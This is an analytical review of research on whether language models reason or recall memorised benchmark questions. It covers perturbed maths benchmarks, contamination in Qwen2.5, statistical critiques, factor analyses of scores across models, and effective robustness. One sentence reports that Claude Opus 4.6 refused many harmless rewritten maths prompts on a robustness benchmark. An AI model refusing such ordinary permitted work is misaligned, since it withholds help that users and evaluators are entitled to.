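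Zhang and colleagues suggest that the leading models did well on GSM1k because they can reason at this level, whether or not they had seen GSM8K. They point out that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop on GSM1k, and that Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the training data for just one model. Their explanation seems right, but it means the test can't detect contamination in a strong model, because a model that can solve 95 percent of the problems would gain almost nothing from remembering the answers.

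### The same questions with changed details

Altering existing questions takes less work than writing new ones. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times. Another version added a clause that contains a number but doesn't affect the answer. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

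These are some of the scores, in percent:

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 11.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-trained) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| Llama 3 8B (instruction-trained) | 74.0 | 74.6 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Changing only the names had little effect, while changing the numbers lowered most scores. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesise that the models can't reason logically and instead imitate solution steps from their training data.

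In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to harder mathematics. They took 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, and edited each one twice, changing as little as possible. One edit changes the answer but leaves the original method working, while the other makes that method fail. In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table, three are picked at random, and the task is to find the probability that the three sit in a row, which is 1/12. In the harder edit, the three present in order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. The three must then sit in a row with the second presenter in the middle, which is true of a third of the arrangements in a row, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes treated this as the original problem and answered 1/12.

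| Model | Original (%) | Old method works (%) | Old method fails (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.27 | 94.98 | 78.49 |
| GPT-4o | 67.03 | 62.01 | 39.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.56 | 31.54 | 10.04 |

o1-mini had no trouble with new numbers but lost 16 points when it needed a new method. That loss mixes two things, since the edits deliberately made the problems harder. To separate them, Huang and colleagues read 20 of o1-mini's wrong answers and attributed 40 percent to a memorised method or assumption. Twenty answers is a small sample, and deciding why a model went wrong takes some judgement.

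Their data also contains a clearer sign of memorisation. The 279 problems come from both the public training part of MATH and its test part. MetaMath-13B, a model specialised in mathematics, solved 32 percent of the original problems from the training part but only 7 percent after the easy edit. On problems from the test part, it scored 5 percent before the edit and 8 percent after. The score fell only on problems from the training part, which suggests that the model had learned those particular problems.

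### Questions generated afresh

A program can also write new questions for every test, as Reasoning Gym does. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondBench*, built 44 algorithmic tasks with 117 variations, from adding lists of numbers to Sudoku and the Tower of Hanoi, and ran 101 models on them. GPT-5 scored highest on the hard suite, averaging 71.68 percent, compared with 56.21 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 27.16 percent for Llama 3.3 70B.

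The ranking is hard to interpret because the GPT-5 score includes runs with tools, and GPT-5 ran at maximum reasoning effort while Gemini 2.5 Pro did not. On the hard suite, Gemini's answers averaged about 900 tokens and GPT-5's about 4,500. Without tools, GPT-5's accuracy over all three suites fell by 16.81 percent from 83.57. Whether that drop is in percentage points or relative to the original score, the result is below Gemini's 74.31.

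Srivastava and colleagues argue that their results show how far older benchmarks overstate reasoning, because models that score above 90 percent on GSM8K reach only about 50 percent on equivalent new tasks. But the new tasks in this comparison come from the hard suite, which includes Sudoku, and Sudoku isn't equivalent to a school word problem. *BeyondBench* has no public counterpart of matching difficulty, so it can't measure a drop in scores between public and new problems. Like Reasoning Gym, it protects against memorised questions but not against practice on the same type of question. Srivastava and colleagues accept this, since they count learning a general method from similar problems as a skill that the benchmark should reward.

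### Qwen2.5 and the MATH benchmark

Sometimes a model reveals its training data directly. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60 percent of a test question and let them continue. The table shows how often, in percent, the model reproduced the rest of the question exactly:

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
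| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024, between the two AIME competitions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6 percent of the truncated MATH500 questions, against 2.4 percent for Llama. On LiveMathBench, Qwen scored 2 percent and Llama 1 percent. Llama's scores are roughly what a model can get by guessing the endings, so the rest of Qwen's correct answers must come from having seen the questions.

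This matters for training studies because many of them measure gains on MATH with Qwen2.5 models. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with rewards assigned by coin toss. The model's score on MATH500 still rose noticeably, while Llama's did not. Much of the rise came from learning the answer template, since the official chat format had lowered the model's score before training.

Wu and colleagues attribute the remainder to recall. GRPO limits how much one update can change a word's probability, here to 20 percent in either direction. A word with a probability of 0.85 would reach the upper limit only at 1.02, which is impossible, so the limit doesn't stop random rewards from raising its probability. A word at 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, and the effects of random rewards mostly cancel out. A model that has memorised an answer gives the words in it high probabilities, so even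 training on random rewards can strengthen the memory.

As a control, they generated arithmetic expressions that no model could have seen. Training with correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these expressions, but training with random rewards did not reliably improve it. This fits their account, but long arithmetic differs from competition problems in other ways besides being new. A closer test would score the randomly rewarded model on competition problems written after it was trained.

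A Qwen2.5 model's gain on MATH can combine better reasoning, a learned format and easier recall of memorized problems. Subtracting the model's score before training doesn't remove the effect of recall, because training may itself make recall easier. In a study that trains on mathematics, recall inflates the in-domain gain and makes the benefits of training look narrower than they were. It inflates the apparent transfer when the training uses puzzles, which may be why Reasoning Gym's puzzle training helped Qwen2.5-3B so much more than Llama on MATH. Wu and colleagues recommend clean tests and more than one family of models. A training run with random rewards would also be a useful check.

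### Other reasons for a drop

#### Memorised answers

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines memorisation as near-exact retrieval of text that usually survives only small changes in wording. Under this definition, a model could still recall a question after a name in it is changed. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes a control that needs no access to training data, in which researchers make small edits that change the right answer and separately paraphrase the question so that the answer stays the same. A model that recites will tend to give the old answer after an edit and may fail on the paraphrase, while a model that reasons should get both right.

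#### A harder new version

Larger numbers make arithmetic harder even when the reasoning is the same. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, examined a GSM-Symbolic template about toys. The original question has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and enough bouncy balls to make 62 toys. The template draws the total number of toys from 100 to 500, so it cannot produce the original question. From a separate test of addition, they estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all the sums right 82.1 percent of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6 percent with smaller ones. This 4.5-point difference is close to the model's total drop of 5.9 points. For Llama 3 8B, the difference was only 0.8 points.

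Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, confirmed that the new questions have larger numbers across the whole dataset. They re-ran 20 of the open models and found a statistically significant drop in 8. When they added the size of the numbers to the statistical model, the drop was no longer significant in 4 of those 8. Asking the models for Python code, so that a computer does the arithmetic, removed the effect of number size.

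#### Chance

Mirzadeh and colleagues compared the average score on 50 new sets with the score on the 100 original questions, and treated the original score as exact, although a score of 87 percent on 100 questions has a standard error of 3.4 points. Allowing for this, Ivanova and colleagues found that only 3 of the 25 models did significantly worse and 1 did better. Two of those four results look unreliable, because the published table gives the base and instruction-trained versions of Gemma 7B the same average score and standard deviation on the new questions, and does the same for the two versions of Llama 3 8B. Someone may have copied the figures from one row to the other.

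In an appendix, Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their drops are not significant under these assumptions, but they doubt that extensive testing adds much. They also treat the spread in scores across the 50 sets as a sign of fragile reasoning. For Gemma 2 9B, the standard deviation was 3.0 points, which is less than the 4.1 points expected from random variation alone if the model had a fixed 79.1 percent chance of answering each question correctly.

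Still, the drops aren't all noise. Ivanova and colleagues found weak evidence of a general decline when they tested seven unrelated models together. If none of 20 models had a real drop, about 1 should look significant by chance, but Długosz and colleagues found 8. For two of these, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, they could find no explanation except patterns learned in training. The right control is more original questions and an analysis that treats all versions of one template as related.

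#### Ambiguous wording

The irrelevant clauses caused the largest drops, and Ivanova and colleagues agree that those drops are significant for every model. But a reader may reasonably wonder why a question mentions small kiwis if they don't matter. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a re-run with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple, where most of the original team worked, had not released these questions, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones. The drop reappeared at about its original size. GPT-5.5 then judged the added clause truly irrelevant in only 117 of the questions. On those, the drop was between 0 and 2 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Progress in models can't explain GPT-4o's recovery, because the same model lost 32 points in the original study.

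The filter was strict, though. It rejected the clause "though last month they were on sale for €12 each", which a careful solver of a problem about today's prices would ignore. o1-preview made this kind of mistake in the original study when it cut a shopping bill by 10 percent because prices had been lower the year before, so some of the original errors were real failures. With 117 questions, a true drop of a few points could also go unnoticed. A second filter, by Claude, kept 36 percent of the questions, and there was still no detectable drop on those, which makes the result more convincing.

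#### Output limits

As on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a model can lose points by reaching the output limit before it finishes an answer. Zhang and colleagues raised the limit for GSM1k from 256 to 1,000 tokens because some answers were being cut off. *BeyondBench* estimates the length of each solution beforehand and leaves out problems that wouldn't fit. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with $n$ disks takes $2^n - 1$ moves of about 12 tokens each, so 8 disks need about 3,060 tokens and 12 disks need about 49,000, more than many models can write. Researchers should also count empty and cut-off answers separately from wrong ones. Llama 3 8B returned many empty answers when Długosz and colleagues changed the format of the worked examples.

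### Whether the drops persist in 2026

The strongest models of early 2026 mostly keep their accuracy on altered questions, but smaller open models often don't. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025 in 13 ways without changing the numbers or the answers. The rewrites include reversing the words, writing the text in a zigzag across a grid, and alternating its words with those of another problem. Each prompt explains how to undo the change. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were largely unaffected, while open models lost up to 54 percent of their accuracy on average and up to 100 percent on some rewrites. Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the prompts, which lowered its score but isn't evidence about its mathematical ability.

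Because the numbers stay the same, harder arithmetic can't explain these losses. But the test doesn't check for contamination, because a model that has decoded the text has the original AIME question and can still recall a memorised answer. Golikov and colleagues also found that open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters did worse on an unaltered problem when they had to solve several unrelated ones before it. Some altered questions may therefore lower scores just by making the model write more first.

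The evidence that models no longer do worse on altered school arithmetic questions comes from tests in English. MGSM-Pro applies the GSM-Symbolic method in nine languages, with five versions of each question, according to Mila's page on the researcher Kosei Uemura. In many languages with little training text, models still did much worse when the digits changed.

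## What scores across many models have in common

The experiments so far measure how a change in training or questions affects the scores of one model or a few. People who take a good out-of-domain score as a sign of general reasoning usually assume that one underlying ability drives scores on many kinds of task. If so, the models that do best on one task should also do best on the others. Researchers can check this with published scores from thousands of models.

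### Correlations and factors

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. If four models score 20, 40, 60 and 80 on one task and 30, 40, 60 and 70 on another, the correlation is 0.99. If the same models score 50, 30, 60 and 40 on a third task, its correlation with the first is 0, so a model's score on the first task does not help predict its score on the third.

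Factor analysis tries to explain many correlations with a few hidden variables, called factors. In the simplest version each model has one hidden ability $f$, and its score on task $i$, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, is

$$x_i = l_i f + e_i$$

The loading $l_i$ is how strongly the task depends on the ability, and $e_i$ is everything specific to the task, including luck. If the $e_i$ are unrelated to each other and to $f$, the correlation between two tasks is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 produce correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. A researcher sees only the correlations but can calculate the loadings from them. For the first task, 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 is 0.81, the square of its loading. That square is also the share of the task's variance (the spread of scores between models) that the factor accounts for. The average share over the three tasks is 65 percent.

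A single factor can nearly always fit the correlations among three tasks, so evidence for one requires more tasks. Even then, a good fit doesn't show that a single ability exists. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, recalls an objection that psychologists have raised since 1916 to the idea of general intelligence in people. If every test draws on many small skills, and different tests share some of those skills, scores will correlate even without a general ability.

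### Nineteen tasks and 4,395 models

Kearns applied factor analysis to BIG-Bench Hard, using the scores of 4,395 open models on the 19 tasks that the OpenLLM Leaderboard reports in full. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.64. The highest was 0.93, between penguins in a table and reasoning about coloured objects, which both require looking up attributes in a list. The lowest was 0.11, between sports understanding and web of lies. Noise may partly explain the low figure. Each web of lies question has only two possible answers, and the leaderboard did not let models write out their steps. If most models were guessing, their ranking on this task was mostly luck and would correlate only weakly with their ranking on any other.

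Larger models tend to do better at everything, so size could also explain why scores on different tasks are correlated. For each task, Kearns fitted a curve predicting the score from the number of parameters. Size accounted for 12 percent of the variance on web of lies and 52 percent on ruin names, a humour task. After subtracting these predictions, the average correlation between tasks was 0.48, and a few pairs were slightly negatively correlated. Size therefore explains some of the agreement between tasks, but not most of it.

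The factor analysis of the raw scores produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72 percent of the variance that the tasks share and had the largest loading on 15 of the 19 tasks. Larger models had higher values on this factor, and Kearns concludes that it is a stand-in for size that earlier researchers mistook for a general ability. Kearns proposes an alternative analysis in which size influences the factors directly and an S-shaped curve, instead of a straight line, links the factors to scores. It produces two large factors, which account for 41 and 36 percent of the shared variance, and a third that accounts for 14 percent.

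The argument has a weak point, because the new version both introduces the S-shaped curve and accounts for size. Kearns also fitted a version with the curve but without size, and its three main factors accounted for 41, 37 and 14 percent. So the curve split the dominant factor, and adding size made almost no difference to the split. Size also accounts for only 47 percent of the variance in the dominant factor. If larger models score higher because they have more of some general ability, then removing the effect of size also removes part of that ability.

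The first factor has its highest loadings on tasks such as counting objects and working out dates, and even fairly small models have some of it. The second is strongest on sarcasm, ruin names and causal judgement, but logical deduction and formal fallacies also depend on it to some extent. The third covers tracking shuffled objects and temporal sequences and appears mostly in the largest models. Reasoning training improved o3-mini's scores on formal tasks far more than on humour and sarcasm, but the second factor combines both kinds of task. This difference may arise because the leaderboard models had to answer without written reasoning.

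### One factor or several in other tests

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed 591 models on 12 tests and found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests. One general factor accounted for 66 percent of the variance. In people, the average correlation between different mental tests is 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the variance. The figures are higher for models partly because their tests are long and models don't get tired, so scores contain little random error. Nine of the 12 tests also came from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, so part of the correlation may come from their shared format.

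Ilić and Gignac expected to find four separate abilities, based on theories of human intelligence, but that structure didn't fit the data. They leave open whether the general factor measures intelligence or "achievement", meaning skill at what the models have already learned. Correlations can't answer this in-domain question unless we know which tests were new to which models.

By contrast, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, concluded that abilities are "not monolithic". Their data covered 29 models and 27 tasks, with an average correlation of 0.56. They settled on three factors that together explained 82 percent of the variance, and interpreted them as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word). The sample was small and the statistical fit was poor. The factors also correlate with one another at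 0.22 to 0.51, so a weaker general ability could still underlie all three.

The study's best evidence against a single ability underlying all the scores comes from instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. Instruction-tuned models tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (correlation 0.44) and lower on the language modelling factor (−0.50). If there were one such ability, a change in training shouldn't push two factors in opposite directions.

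Newer studies mostly find one large factor, but its size depends heavily on which models they include. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor explains 75 percent of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks, and interprets this as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing. Krakauer found that one factor explained 90 percent of the variance across 19 models and five benchmarks, partly because later models tend to score higher on all five. After the trend with release date was removed, it explained 77 percent.

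Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks in its data, with 0.79 for pairs in the same category (such as two mathematics tests) and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. It warns that benchmarks with scores for models from a wide range of years tend to correlate, because models released far apart in time rank in the same order on almost any test.

Krakauer also argues that the general factor is weakening. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92 percent of the variance among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64 percent among models released from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. The later group contains only four models, however, and four models with random scores on four benchmarks would give a first component that explains about 60 percent of the variance on average. The 64 percent result therefore can't show whether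 a general factor is still there. When Krakauer added models one by one in order of release instead of splitting them into periods, the first component always explained more than 90 percent of the variance.

Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and cut them to 591 because many were near-copies of one another. Kearns kept all 4,395 models with complete results, although the leaderboard's 4,576 entries covered only 64 architectures. These models therefore provide much less independent evidence than 4,395 unrelated models would.

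### Predicting one task from the others

Regular patterns in scores can be useful for forecasting, whatever their cause. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) uses principal component analysis, a relative of factor analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance, then the sum that captures the most of the remaining variance, and so on. Unlike factor analysis, it has no error term for each task, so variation specific to individual tests ends up in the components. Across 77 base models, the first component captured nearly 80 percent of the variance and the first three together captured about 97 percent.

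Three numbers, $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$, therefore describe a model fairly well. To forecast the share of correct answers $p$ on a new task, Ruan and colleagues fit

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_1 s_1 + \beta_2 s_2 + \beta_3 s_3 + \alpha$$

on weaker models and extend the curve to stronger ones. In this way they accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would do on tests of agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, using only models weaker than GPT-3.5.

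Kearns compared this method with the factor model on BIG-Bench Hard. Each task took a turn as the held-out task:

1. Estimate the models' abilities from their scores on the other 18 tasks.
2. Learn how the held-out task depends on those abilities, using the 80 percent of models that scored lowest on it.
3. Predict the scores of the top 20 percent.

The average squared error, measured on a transformed scale rather than in percentage points, was 1.156 for Kearns's model, 1.473 for the older method of Ruan and colleagues, and 3.561 for a prediction from size alone. Kearns's model did better than the older method on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference between their average errors is not statistically significant. If the two methods were equally good, a difference this large would arise by chance about 64 percent of the time (p = 0.637). That test treats the two sets of errors as unrelated,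 although both methods predicted the same tasks. Pairing the published errors task by task lowers the figure to about 18 percent, which is still too high to establish a difference. One task, temporal sequences, accounts for 70 percent of the advantage of Kearns's model.

When Kearns describes these as predictions for "out-of-distribution" benchmarks, the phrase means that the held-out task is new to the statistical model that predicts the scores. The task isn't necessarily new to the language models, some of which may have trained on BIG-Bench Hard questions. An accurate prediction therefore shows that scores on the 19 tasks move together in a regular way, but not that any language model can handle a kind of task that is new to it.

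### A deep ability or many separate efforts

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible reasons why one large factor might underlie scores across many models, both of which would produce much the same scores. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things.

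In the deep world, a high score on familiar tasks is good evidence of how a model will do on out-of-domain tests, but in the contingent world it is evidence only about tasks that developers have worked on.

In Epoch AI's data on recent benchmarks, the first component explains about half of the variance. The second is only borderline significant, and it separates models that are good at agent tasks from models that are good at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models with the highest values on the second component were all versions of Claude, which fits Anthropic's focus on agents that write code. That work did not also make the models exceptional at advanced mathematics, though one might expect it to if all abilities rose together. Epoch AI acknowledges that this is weak evidence for the contingent view.

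A better test would be to check whether scores on an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual follow the general factor. But outsiders can't tell what is unusual for a model without knowing what it trained on.

### Accuracy on the line

Factor analysis treats all tests alike, but research on image recognition has studied the same kind of agreement between scores while separating in-domain from out-of-domain tests. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained models on one set of images, tested each on new images from the same source and on images from a different source, and plotted one accuracy against the other. They repeated this for several training sets, with more than 3,000 models in all.

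The points often fell almost exactly on a straight line. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten categories, a line explained 99.7 percent of the variation in accuracy on CIFAR-10.2, a newer set that other researchers had built in nearly the same way. Very different types of model fell on the same line, and training for longer or on more images moved a model along it.

This linear pattern is much more regular than the classical theory requires. Bounds like the one Ben-David and colleagues proved limit how much worse a model can do on new data, but the points could be scattered anywhere within that limit. The line also differs from the diagonal where the two accuracies are equal, so models can lose accuracy on new data by a predictable amount.

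Miller and colleagues drew the line after converting each accuracy $a$ to $\Phi^{-1}(a)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution. This stretches the scale near 100 percent, because going from 98 to 99 percent halves a model's errors, while going from 50 to 51 percent hardly changes them.

### Effective robustness

The line gives researchers a way to ask whether a model generalises better than its in-domain accuracy would suggest. Effective robustness is a model's out-of-domain accuracy minus the accuracy that the line predicts from its in-domain accuracy:

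$$\text{effective robustness} = a_{\text{out}} - \Phi\big(m\,\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{in}}) + b\big)$$

where $m$ and $b$ are the slope and intercept of the line. Here are three invented models, with a line whose slope is 1 and whose intercept is −0.6 (all figures in percent or points):

| Model | In-domain | Out-of-domain | Predicted by the line | Gap | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
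| A | 80 | 60 | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| B | 90 | 75 | 75 | 15 | 0 |
| C | 80 | 66 | 60 | 14 | +6 |

B has a smaller gap than A only because it is more accurate overall, and both fall exactly on the line. C scores lower out-of-domain than B but has learned something that carries over better than usual. The measure therefore avoids a weakness of the gap, which changes with the difficulty of the tests and the general quality of the model. Unlike a gain, it doesn't require an earlier version of the model, but it does require many other models to determine the line.

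Sometimes in-domain accuracy is a poor guide to out-of-domain accuracy. Miller and colleagues also tested models on slides of breast tissue from a hospital that had supplied no training images. Models with 95 percent accuracy in-domain scored anywhere from about 50 percent (chance level) to 95 percent on these slides. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), another image study, models with higher in-domain accuracy did worse out-of-domain when many training labels were wrong and the images contained a misleading cue. The usual upward trend returned when the researchers stopped training before the models had memorised the wrong labels.

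### Tests on language models

Few researchers have tested either idea directly on language models. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues came closest in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025). They fine-tuned models with 2.7 to 32 billion parameters on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They trained each model on up to 128 examples from one of two datasets. At several points during training, they measured in-domain accuracy and accuracy on seven other datasets.

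For each of the seven datasets, they predicted accuracy from in-domain accuracy and subtracted the prediction from the actual score. The remainder is effective robustness, though they don't use that term. They then checked whether the remainders for different datasets were correlated, as they should be if models acquire a general ability to handle unfamiliar data.

Correlations between datasets followed no consistent pattern across models. Two datasets could have a strong positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and larger models showed no clearer pattern. Average scores were much more consistent, with the largest models ahead on most of the datasets. But even the largest model in one family scored 86.0 percent on one out-of-domain dataset and 49.7 percent on another, where guessing would score 50 percent.

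These results suggest that, after adjusting for in-domain accuracy, a good score on one out-of-domain test is poor evidence of a good score on another. They don't rule out a general factor across models, because Boglioni and colleagues compared points within a training run, where a model's size and pre-training don't change. Scores on several datasets were also close to chance, so the differences left after the adjustment are mostly noise. The study covers only one task, which is far narrower than BIG-Bench Hard.

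*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compares models' accuracy with how consistently they answer paraphrases of a question. The correlation was 0.79 among larger models, so the more accurate ones tended to be more consistent, but it was −0.51 among smaller models. A trend among larger models may therefore reverse among smaller ones, and a single trend line through both groups would not fit either group well.

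### Why the line needs an agreed in-domain test

Miller and colleagues could draw their lines because nearly all the models in each plot had trained on the same images, so the same test was in-domain for all of them. Models trained on different data have no such common test. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) compares image models trained on two different collections, ImageNet and YFCC. Taking the in-domain test from one collection or the other leads to contradictory conclusions about which models are more robust. The paper therefore predicts out-of-domain accuracy from accuracy on both in-domain tests together.

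Comparing language models' in-domain and out-of-domain scores would take an in-domain test set matched to each model's training data, which developers of the leading models don't disclose. Using a popular benchmark instead can distort the results. If a model has memorised the benchmark's answers, the line fitted to many models' scores predicts too high a score elsewhere, and the model looks more fragile than it is. Training on the supposed out-of-domain test has the opposite effect.

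Fine-tuning studies on BIG-Bench Hard avoid part of this problem. All student models trained on BBH-train share an in-domain test, BBH-test, although their pre-training data may differ. Training a few dozen students from one starting model, with different methods and amounts of data, would show whether their in-domain and out-of-domain scores follow a line.

In the few published results, in-domain accuracy doesn't seem to predict out-of-domain accuracy well. In the distillation experiments, the two students that started from LLaMA3-8B were less than 2 points apart in-domain but more than 17 points apart on the easy AI2 science questions. No line based on in-domain accuracy could predict both science scores well. If the difference comes mainly from how reliably each student states its answer, effective robustness would depend on formatting as well as reasoning.
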